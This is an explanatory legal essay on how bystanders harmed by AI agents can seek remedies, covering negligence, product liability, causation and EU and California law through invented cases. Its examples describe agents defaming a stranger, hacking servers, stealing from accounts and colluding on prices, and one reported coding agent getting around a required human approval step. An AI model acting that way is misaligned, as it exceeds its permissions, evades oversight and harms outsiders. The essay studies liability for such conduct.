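# Remedies for people harmed by AI agents that others deployed

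## Who is a bystander, and what difference does the missing contract make?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments with little step-by-step human direction. An agent that goes wrong can cost its user money, but it can also harm people who never used it, bought it or agreed to anyone's terms. These outsiders depend mostly on the general law of civil wrongs, much of which British and American judges developed in cases about mail coaches, cars and bottled ginger beer.

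Suppose Daniel is losing an argument about cycle lanes on an internet forum. He tells his agent to win it and goes to bed. The other side keeps quoting an article by Ruth, a self-employed surveyor who has never visited the forum. While Daniel sleeps, the agent publishes a web page falsely claiming that Ruth's professional body expelled her for fraud, and emails the link to the clients listed on her website. Within a week, two of them have cancelled work, and a company that was about to hire her has stopped answering. This case is invented, but agents have already damaged real strangers' reputations and computers.

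The company that built the agent, here called Larkfield, is its developer, meaning whoever builds the model or the agent software. Daniel is the operator because he set the agent running for his own purposes. Ruth is a bystander because an agent has harmed her and she has no contract with its developer or its operator. Real supply chains are longer. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA (2026), distinguishes in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* between the firms that supply the model, the tools, the building platform and the finished system, and notes that one company may fill several of these roles. EU law calls a professional operator a "deployer", but Daniel is not one because he was arguing in his spare time.

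The agent itself cannot be a defendant. If Daniel had hired a human publicist who told the same lies, Ruth could have sued the publicist and possibly Daniel as well. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that human agents, unlike software agents, face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving. Ruth therefore has one fewer potential defendant and must trace the harm to a person or a company.

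### What the contract does for Daniel

Daniel accepted Larkfield's terms before he first ran the agent, so he has a contract with Larkfield. The contract may include a promise that the software will work as described, entitle him to a refund if it does not, and specify which court or tribunal will hear a dispute. A customer who proves a broken promise often does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and can claim for lost money even if there was no physical damage.

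The same terms can also take away much of the customer's protection. A liability cap limits how much the customer can recover, sometimes to the fees they have paid. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In an IMDA worked example, the seller of a personal-assistant agent warns that it may act unexpectedly and makes users responsible for whatever it does. Some countries restrict such disclaimers by statute, but IMDA's working group of lawyers still worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the burden.

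Under the rule of privity of contract, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. Ruth therefore cannot rely on anything Larkfield promised Daniel about safety, and Larkfield cannot hold her to its cap or send her to arbitration. For someone with a serious injury, an uncapped claim in open court could be worth more than any claim the customer has. But she must first find a duty that somebody owed her without any agreement, either under a statute or in tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue without having a contract).

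Claims are usually harder to bring without a contract. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English private law applies to new technology, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability among the firms in the supply chain. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, observes in *New statement on liability for AI harms* that the issues become more difficult where no contract exists.

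### How strangers to a contract gained the right to sue

For much of the nineteenth century, English judges applied privity to accident claims as well as contract claims. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a Court of Exchequer case, Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in safe repair. Other contractors provided the horses and hired Winterbottom to drive. In August 1840 the coach broke down on the road to Holyhead because of hidden defects, throwing him from his seat and leaving him lame for life.

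He lost, and the court never decided whether Wright had been careless. Lord Abinger feared "an infinity of actions," because if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and even a person who happened to be passing along the road. He accepted that the driver might have no remedy against anyone. Baron Alderson thought the driver could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract. A hired coachman could not realistically have done that, and it is even less realistic for Ruth.

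The New York Court of Appeals rejected this approach in 1916. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of defective wood collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it, though there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that the law itself imposes a duty of care on a manufacturer, whatever its contracts, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Buick's argument that it owed a duty only to its own buyer would have protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to drive the car.

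Cardozo's rule applied only if the danger was probable, not merely possible, and he left open whether the maker of a component, and not only the maker of the finished product, could be liable to an injured person. A developer whose model is part of another firm's agent might raise the same question today. Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, noting that the wheel's manufacturer had supplied Buick with eighty thousand wheels without a known case of defective wood. The decision nonetheless prevailed. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article, quotes a standard textbook's conclusion that Cardozo "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases".

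Britain followed in 1932. May Donoghue said that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone. Lord Atkin (1932), in *M'Alister (or Donoghue) v Stevenson*, reasoned that people must take care not to injure their neighbours, and that in law one's neighbours are "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind. He cited Cardozo with approval. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, considered *Winterbottom* closely applicable and said that judges could not add to the common law just to help a deserving claimant who fell outside it. The House of Lords decided only that a manufacturer could owe such a duty. It assumed that Donoghue's story was true and sent the case back to the Scottish courts.

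MacPherson had bought the car and Donoghue had drunk the ginger beer, but Anna May Waters was only driving on the same California road as a defective Rambler station wagon. In April 1962 the Rambler, six weeks old and with fewer than 2,800 miles on it, threw sparks from underneath, swerved across the road and hit her car. Expert evidence pointed to a drive shaft that had come loose.

California already made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness, and Peters (1969), in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, extended that liability to bystanders, against the retailer as well as the manufacturer. Peters reasoned that "the bystander is in greater need of protection" because, unlike a buyer, a person in the oncoming lane cannot inspect the car or choose a reputable maker. Peters also noted that a seller's attempts to limit its liability by contract made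 no difference. A year later an Arizona court, in *Caruth v. Mariani* (1970), found that every state with strict tort liability had extended it to bystanders when asked to.

### The routes to liability

No court appears to have ruled directly on who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes loss, according to a 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal. The UK taskforce nevertheless concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, as the technology-law society SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). IMDA's working group was similarly confident about the legal principles but expected claimants to have serious trouble proving their cases in practice. In a civil court, a claimant must normally show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not.

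**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Ruth would have to prove that Daniel or Larkfield owed her a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or firm in their position, and so caused a loss of a kind they could have foreseen. Whether they owed her a duty may be disputed. When IMDA's group discussed an agent that hacks a stranger's servers, it argued partly about whether the company that supplied the agent had a close enough relationship with the victims, since a duty to all of them might amount to a duty to the whole world, which was much the same worry Lord Abinger had about the mail coach.

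Under **strict liability**, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Courts have generally limited that rule to the escape of dangerous things, and IMDA's group disagreed over whether an agent resembles one. **Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. It is often strict, as it was for Waters, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Whether software counts as a product depends on the country; the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes it.

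**Vicarious liability** makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's careless driving. The wrongdoer must be a legal person, so courts cannot easily apply the doctrine to an AI agent, but they can apply it to a human who uses one. If Daniel had been arguing for his employer as part of his job, Ruth might have a claim against the employer for Daniel's carelessness.

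Other torts and statutes cover particular wrongs, such as defamation, fraud, discrimination and the misuse of personal data. IMDA notes that statutes written in technology-neutral terms still apply to people who act through agents. A bystander may be able to rely on several of these laws at once.

### What a court can order

The ordinary remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to put the victim, as far as money can, in the position she would have been in without the wrong. For Ruth, that might include the fees she lost from the cancelled work and compensation for the injury to her reputation. But an award is worth only what she can collect. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he is too poor to pay or too hard to reach, and a man who runs agents from his bedroom may well be judgment-proof.

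Money will not take down the web page, so Ruth also needs an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction could require Daniel to shut the agent off. Ruth may also want the false statement removed and a correction sent to everyone who received it. Whether she can get these orders depends on the country and the type of claim, and American courts are especially wary of orders that restrain speech.

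Disgorgement makes the defendant hand over the profit from a wrong, even if it exceeds the victim's loss. This remedy would matter if a business had used an agent to steal a competitor's trade secrets. Courts seldom order it for carelessness, and Daniel made no profit from his argument.

### Why the kind of harm matters

The coachman, MacPherson, Donoghue and Waters all complained of bodily injury. Tort law protects the body and physical property broadly, and a person who proves carelessness can usually also recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost because of a broken leg. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. In Britain and the United States, a bystander generally cannot recover it in negligence unless a special rule applies. The German civil code does not include wealth as such among the interests its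 main negligence provision protects, while French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss.

The main reason for the restriction is that financial loss spreads much further than physical damage. A careless act that injures three people may cost thousands of customers, suppliers and employees some money, and nobody can estimate the total in advance. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (English Court of Appeal, 1972), a contractor's workmen carelessly damaged the cable that powered a steelworks. The owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and for the lost profit on that batch, but not for four more batches that it could not melt while the power was off. One of the three judges would have allowed the whole claim, since the contractor could foresee both losses equally well.

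Defenders of the rule add that businesses can insure against interruptions or bargain for protection. That argument is weak for Ruth, who had no reason to bargain with Larkfield and did not know Daniel's agent existed. The worry about numbers is harder to dismiss. Many people may run the same agent software, and some of IMDA's group warned that the harm may spread widely and unpredictably.

Agents that work through screens and networks will often cause this sort of loss. In the hacking case that IMDA's group considered, an AI personal assistant trying to book its user into a class breaks into a cloud provider's servers. Nobody is physically injured, but the provider loses money through downtime, and strangers whose documents leak suffer identity theft.

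Bystanders with such losses need a legal rule specific to their kind of harm. Defamation law protects reputation, and discrimination law can protect a person who loses a job or a tenancy for a prohibited reason. People can also claim for purely financial loss caused by fraud, or by careless advice from someone who took responsibility for its accuracy. Ruth is fairly well placed because the agent published a falsehood about her. If it had instead disabled another company's booking website, through which she finds her clients, she might have lost the same amount of money but had a much weaker claim, because the damaged system was not hers.

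## Whose fault is it when an agent harms a stranger?

Ruth lost clients and her reputation, so defamation law will probably help her more than negligence, which is most useful to people with physical injuries. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and switches on the electric stove while the resident sleeps, starting a fire. Suppose Daniel gives Larkfield's agent control of his flat and tells it to keep the place warm. One winter night the boiler fails. The agent turns on the stove to heat the kitchen, a tea towel catches fire, and the fire spreads to the flat upstairs and burns his neighbour, Grace.

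Like Ruth, Grace must prove duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm. American lawyers call the last element proximate cause and English lawyers call it remoteness. Foreseeability also affects duty and breach, so a defendant can use the agent's unpredictability against her on three of these four elements.

### Who owed Grace a duty?

Whether a defendant owed Grace a duty of care is a question of law, so a judge decides it, possibly before she has seen any of the defendants' documents. Daniel would struggle to deny that he owed her a duty, because anyone who lets software operate a stove in a block of flats can foresee a fire reaching the neighbours. Larkfield has more grounds to deny one, since it sold a general assistant, Daniel chose to connect it to the stove, and nobody at the company had heard of Grace. She would answer that *Donoghue* settled the last point in 1932. To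 answer the other two, she needs Larkfield's records of what its customers connect to the agent, which she does not have.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement offers her some help. Lavy and colleagues confined it to harm that nobody caused deliberately, which fits the fire. A&O Shearman lists among its more surprising conclusions that developers could be liable if they have created a "source of danger", and that sending out software updates could support a duty of care for the firm that built the application. Claimants would find it harder to sue the company behind a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which other firms build, because they would have to show that the company could foresee the particular use. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* highlights the broader point that the more a system can do without human input,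 the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

American states disagree about how much foreseeability should matter when a court decides whether someone owed a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard dislodged a passenger's package. It contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe care to everyone and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides how far responsibility extends.

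Most states still consider foreseeability at the duty stage, but Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it. By Abungu's account, Oregon's courts in effect presume that it exists, while Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons displace it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose.

### Abungu's case for a broader duty

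New York's method worries Abungu most. In another of his examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the mistake, because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agrees, the family can lose at summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and no jury will consider whether the developer was careless. Abungu notes that Kentucky moved away from this method largely to stop its judges from granting summary judgment too often.

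Abungu proposes that courts keep the existing rules wherever they already favour claimants. Where judges examine duty case by case, he would have them instead treat one broad category of harm as foreseeable: any personal injury, to anyone, from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause on the particular facts. In states such as Iowa, which presume a duty, he would let policy override the presumption only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security.

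He favours claimants because he thinks developers chose the unpredictability they now cite in their defence. In his view, they could have used decision trees or written rules, which people can inspect, but preferred large neural networks because these perform better. The engineering argument is not very convincing, because no decision tree could run Daniel's flat from a one-line request. Larkfield's practical choice was whether to sell such an agent at all. It chose to sell one and takes the profit, while Grace had no say.

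Lord Abinger would have expected endless lawsuits from a duty owed to anyone an agent might injure. Abungu reasonably answers that duty is only the first step in a negligence claim, and a developer that took proper care in designing, testing and releasing its agent can still win at the later steps. He also limits the proposal to personal injury, which excludes the long chains of financial loss that trouble judges most. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whose work on duty he discusses, object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter when courts consider breach and proximate cause, and that a broad duty might push developers towards designs that people can inspect.

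These limits control a developer's potential damages better than its legal costs. More cases would reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, and even a careful developer might settle to avoid the expense. But reaching that stage may be the main benefit for Grace, because it is how she would get Larkfield's test results. The proposal would not help Ruth or the cloud provider in IMDA's hacking example, because their losses do not come from personal injury.

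### What counts as careless

Grace must next show that each defendant took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the same position. American juries weigh how likely an injury was, how serious it could have been and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

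Suppose the agent could have woken Daniel to ask permission before switching on anything hot. If each interruption costs him the equivalent of 50 pence and removes a one-in-a-million chance of a £2 million fire, asking prevents £2 of damage on average, so not asking is careless. But Grace does not know how likely a fire was. Larkfield may have a fair idea, because it holds the test results and other customers' complaints.

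In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would require an agent to describe its planned act and wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, legally consequential, financially significant or likely to affect outsiders. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask permission for some technical operations. Yao is concerned with whether agents also stop before acts that matter legally, such as committing a user to a large payment or publishing a factual claim about someone.

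The lawyers whom IMDA convened generally agreed that a firm with too few safeguards in the areas it controls would be in breach, but they could not say how many were enough. Some thought model developers should guard against general risks, such as data leaks, and leave the dangers of a particular use to the business that deploys the agent. Others thought developers had the most control over their models and should do more. The group also heard of a coding agent that had fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. A firm could cite that approval rule as evidence of care, though a claimant could reply that the agent avoided it easily.

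Larkfield would probably say that its safeguards matched those of its competitors. American courts treat industry custom as evidence but not proof, because a whole industry can be careless. Larkfield might also say that Daniel had switched off the permission prompts. Daniel would say that he was an ordinary customer using the product for a purpose it was sold for, and that he was asleep. Neither can escape liability just by showing that this particular fire was improbable. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same risks. Courts also try not to judge with hindsight, so an incident report that reached Larkfield a week before the fire would help Grace far more than one that arrived a week after.

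### Proving the cause

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If Grace complains about the missing permission prompt, she can meet this test fairly easily, since Daniel would presumably have refused permission. If she says that Larkfield trained or tested the model badly, she must show that better training or testing would have made it act differently that night. Rerunning the same instruction may not settle this, because the agent may do something else the second time.

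Some of IMDA's group thought this close to impossible. Programmers can examine ordinary code if the developer hands it over, but nobody can say definitively how many examples it takes to train a model properly or how varied they must be. IMDA also warns that any written explanation an agent gives of its reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its decision. Other members replied that evidence is often hard to get and that judges could adapt the law case by case. They may be right about the law, but bringing such a case would still mean paying expert witnesses.

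English judges have relaxed the test before. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had breathed in the dust while working for more than one employer. Scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from employers who had wrongfully increased the risk. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce suggests that "the scientific impossibility of showing the correct counterfactual" might lead a court to approach causation differently for AI as well. This suggestion is tentative, so Grace could not safely base her whole case on it.

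Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) treats *Fairchild* separately from another possible answer, the rule on material contribution. As Deka Chambers explains it, a careless party can be liable for contributing materially to the damage even if its carelessness alone was not a but-for cause. The rule requires that there be several wrongdoers and that the damage would not have happened without their combined carelessness. It might help Grace if Larkfield left out the prompt and Daniel left the towel on the stove, but it would not help her if only one of them had been careless.

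Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks many scholars exaggerate how new these problems are. He compares them with medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment, and argues that courts can extend the solutions they developed there. Some American states, for example, allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery. The House of Lords refused to allow this in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), so the comparison is less helpful to claimants in England.

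Changing who must prove causation may help more. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Abungu cites the case as an example of burden-shifting. Under a similar proposal by Yao, a firm that controls an agent's logging would have to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If the records were missing or selective, a court could draw an inference against the firm or make it disprove the claim. This would address Grace's main weakness, which is that the other side has the evidence.

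Both defendants may argue that the agent's own decision to use the stove broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the fire, as another person's free and deliberate act can. Deka Chambers reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a human child on this point. English judges have long been reluctant to let careless adults blame children. In *Lynch v Nurdin* (1841), a carter left his horse and cart unattended in the street. One child climbed on, another led the horse forward, and the first fell and was hurt. The carter's employer had to pay. If judges accept the comparison, blaming the agent will not help Daniel or Larkfield much.

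### An unexpected route to a foreseeable harm

Grace still has to show that her burns were a foreseeable kind of harm. IMDA separates three things that a defendant might foresee: the risk that the agent will cause some harm, the type of harm, and the manner in which it happens. Foreseeability of the risk matters to duty, and foreseeability of the type of harm limits damages. The manner generally does not have to be foreseeable.

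*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which IMDA cites, shows the difference. Post Office workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. He recovered damages because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Grace has a similar argument. Larkfield may never have imagined an agent using a stove as a radiator, but burns are the obvious danger of giving an agent control of a stove.

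Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. IMDA gives the example of an agent that trades for a company and steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen some kind of financial loss, perhaps from bad trades. This reasoning doesn't quite cover bystanders, because the losses a company expects from bad trades are mostly its own or its customers', while the theft hurts strangers. IMDA concedes that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the way it was caused.

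Some of its members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so firms that use them foresee and accept that risk. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that operators ought to know such harm is possible because there are published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions. They are also promoting their own system for controlling agents, but their legal argument does not depend on it. The argument's weakness is that knowing something may go wrong does not tell Daniel what to do about it. It is a better argument against a company that sells thousands of agents and can study their failures.

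Abungu, Herbosch and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil all want courts to ask whether the general category of harm was foreseeable. This test would cover most fires and thefts, but not a type of harm that nobody could have anticipated. IMDA accepts that the victim might then have no claim against anyone.

### Employee, contractor or tool?

If Daniel had employed a caretaker who carelessly set fire to the kitchen, he would be vicariously liable to Grace, even if he had been careful himself. One could treat an operator as the agent's employer, since the operator also gives the orders and benefits from the work.

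Even when the worker is human, an employer is liable only if the worker was acting within the scope of the job. Judges distinguish a detour, which is a small departure from the job, from a larger one, which an 1834 case about a cart called "a frolic of his own". A caretaker who uses the wrong appliance to warm a flat is still acting within the scope of the job, but one who holds a party there and burns the place down probably is not.

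The more basic difficulty is that an agent is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong for which Daniel could be vicariously liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce rejects vicarious liability for an AI tool for this reason, but accepts it for a person who carelessly misuses AI at work. The final statement also expands on non-delegable duties, which a person must ensure are performed even when someone else does the work. A hospital may owe such a duty to its patients. Strangers seldom have that kind of relationship with an operator, so this addition will help few bystanders.

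A court can sometimes hold the operator liable more directly by treating the software's actions as the operator's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer. IMDA's lawyers thought that courts could similarly "look through" an agent that follows instructions to the person who gave them. This is much harder when the agent departs from its instructions. The group briefly considered the law of agency, under which one person authorises another to act for them, but chose to focus on contract and tort.

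Yao accepts that an agent is not a person but still borrows from the law on employees and contractors. He looks at control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. He would have courts use the agent's log to examine the step that caused the harm. They would check whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of smaller goals and actions connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed into high-risk territory without asking. Reliance matters mainly when a person follows an agent's advice, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Grace did not rely on an agent's advice, so the other four factors will decide her claim.

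If the log connects the stove to Daniel's request for warmth, Yao would treat the agent like an independent contractor. A customer who hires a roofer chooses the result but leaves the method to the roofer, and is generally not liable if the roofer is careless. Daniel would therefore usually not be liable unless he had knowingly given the agent too much freedom. The developer or deployer that failed to restrict the agent would be responsible instead. If the agent had abandoned Daniel's goal and pursued one of its own, Yao would call that a frolic. Daniel would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

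Both analogies shift liability towards the developer, which is their weakness for a victim. When a customer isn't liable for a careless roofer, the victim can still sue the roofer. But if Daniel is excused and the developer is insolvent or abroad, Grace may have nobody to recover damages from. Daniel is also not much like the roofer's customer, because he can change the agent's permissions or turn it off at any moment.

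Herbosch would change less. He analyzes the economic effects of liability and concludes that AI agents are mostly like other products, with some special problems where systems are very complex or where much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. Yao also believes that existing law has the necessary tools, but says that a broad view of foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide blame among several parties. He is right about foreseeability, but his method depends on a detailed log, which an operator running an agent from home may not have kept.

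### California's rule on autonomy

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. According to Yao, it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself. Neither Larkfield nor Daniel could answer Grace's claim simply by saying that the agent turned on the stove by itself. Plaintiffs are already relying on the section in suits over agents that broke into strangers' computers.

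The section does not remove other defences. Larkfield can still argue that it tested the agent properly, that better testing would have made no difference, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, or that Daniel was more to blame. The section also does not create strict liability, because Grace must still prove carelessness, along with duty, causation and the rest of her claim. Whether fault is the right test for such risks is a separate question, and much of the debate about it is economic.

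A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent would do. Judges will have to decide when the second argument is only the first in different words. Yao's frolic analogy raises the same problem, because an operator who says that the agent abandoned its assigned task to pursue its own goal comes close to making the argument that the statute forbids.

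### Supplying the wrong person

Grace's case concerns a dangerous act by an agent, but sometimes the danger comes from the agent's user. Under the American doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously can be liable when that person hurts somebody. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Unlike vicarious liability, this doctrine holds the lender liable for their own carelessness in lending the car.

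*Doe v. OpenAI*, a complaint filed in April 2026, applies the theory to a chatbot rather than an agent acting on its own. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and filing it does not establish that the doctrine covers an online service, which a company provides continuously and never physically hands over. If the doctrine does cover online services, their continuous nature could help a claimant, because a company can learn that a customer is dangerous after the account opens and still close it.

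The same theory could apply to agents. Suppose three people had told Larkfield that Daniel was using its agent to threaten them, and Larkfield had kept his account open. A fourth victim could argue that Larkfield knew about the threats and could easily have closed the account. She would still need to prove that the warnings had reached Larkfield, but that may be easier than proving a fault in the model. If no one had warned Larkfield, it would have had no reason to single Daniel out, and her case would be weak.

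### When several agents are involved

Now suppose that Daniel's boiler was off because his energy supplier's agent had turned it off for an hour to reduce demand, as his tariff allowed, rather than because it had broken down. His own agent responded by turning on the stove. Each agent's action might have been harmless if the other had behaved differently. Grace would have to get records from two companies and work out how the agents affected each other. The rule on material contribution might help her if both companies had been careless, but not if both had taken reasonable care.

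IMDA expects agents from different companies to deal with one another and warns that this may produce unpredictable behaviour. According to Access Partnership's summary, its list of potentially responsible firms also includes suppliers of software for coordinating complicated tasks. Solicitors Journal notes that the UK statement covers AI in general and does not focus on agents. Blycha and colleagues raise a harder case, in which agents from different organisations pursue a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing, though nobody told them to.

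IMDA leaves open who should bear a loss when everyone took the relevant precautions and an agent did something unforeseeable. It suggests considering how transparent the parties were, whether those who gain from the agent also carry its risks, and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. It also proposes studying simpler dispute procedures and legal presumptions that would make claims easier to prove. Grace gained nothing from either agent and relied on neither, so those considerations favour her. But they are suggestions for policymakers. Under ordinary negligence law, she would bear the loss herself if nobody was careless.

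## When can a bystander claim for a defective product?

Product liability would let Grace recover damages even if Larkfield had been careful, provided that its agent was defective and the defect caused her burns. She would have to prove the defect, because an agent can do harm without being defective, just as a kitchen knife can. Only a more radical proposal, liability without any defect, would remove that requirement.

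### Three kinds of defect

American courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like the bad wheel on MacPherson's Buick. Copies of software are normally identical, so these defects should be rare in agents, but Larkfield might send some customers a corrupted update or release a test version by mistake. Grace could also argue that using a stove as a radiator departs from the agent's design. Larkfield would answer that every copy has the same tendency, so any defect is in the design itself.

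A design defect is present in every copy. Grace would argue that no agent should be able to switch on something hot without asking, and most claims about agents will probably allege a design defect. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a risk. Larkfield could have told its customers to keep the agent away from cookers. But the warning would have gone to Daniel, so Grace would have to show that he would have read and followed it.

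### Whose expectations count?

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This can work badly for bystanders, because a danger that is obvious to the user may injure somebody else. In *Batts v. Tow-Motor Forklift* (1992), a forklift with no reversing alarm backed into a worker. He lost in a federal appeals court applying Mississippi law, largely because the missing alarm was obvious. Mississippi's supreme court adopted a different test the next year. Similarly, an operator who knows that agents improvise may expect some strange behaviour, but Grace has never heard of the agent and so has no expectations about it.

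Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and courts usually decide this by comparing it with a reasonable alternative. The test resembles Learned Hand's formula but applies to the product rather than the maker's conduct, and an injury to Grace counts as much as an injury to Daniel. The permission prompt's benefits outweigh its burden under either test, so the design without it fails. Larkfield could reply that customers buy an agent so that it can work while they sleep, which is a good argument against requiring permission for every action but a weak one against requiring it for the stove.

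Claimants usually need experts and the maker's design documents to show that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. California reduced that burden in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A claimant there may use either test, and once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Most states leave the burden of proof on the claimant.

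The EU has a single test, in Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Under one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter that Grace did not know about the agent.

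Courts must also consider foreseeable use, the effect of connected products and any ability of the product to learn after sale. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under another recital, the manufacturer of a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do. Still, this one makes it much harder for Larkfield to blame the agent's unpredictability.

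### Who can be sued under the directive?

Software is a product under Article 4 of the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. This ends a long dispute over the old law, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian practitioner's guide (Januschewsky 2026). Information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the contents of an e-book.

Larkfield is liable as the manufacturer. If Larkfield built the agent on another company's defective model, that company can be liable too, so EU law answers the question about component makers that Cardozo left open. Grace could recover the whole award from either company. Larkfield could not reduce the award by pointing to the towel Daniel left on the stove, and nothing in its contracts could limit her claim.

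The directive's list of defendants does not include ordinary operators like Daniel, so Grace can sue him only under national law, normally by proving fault. But a business that substantially modifies an agent and then markets it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer. A business that builds an agent for internal use may also become one, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a first commercial use can count as putting the product into service. Januschewsky considers himself safe with the tools he writes only for himself because he does not market them, but the definition is not limited to marketed products. A courier company that writes its own dispatching agent could therefore be liable to people the agent injures.

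If Larkfield is outside the EU, Grace can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, meaning a firm that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product. A distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible firm in the EU or its own supplier within a month. These rules fit physical goods better than agents, because nobody stores or packs a program that customers open in a browser, so Grace may have to pursue a foreign company directly.

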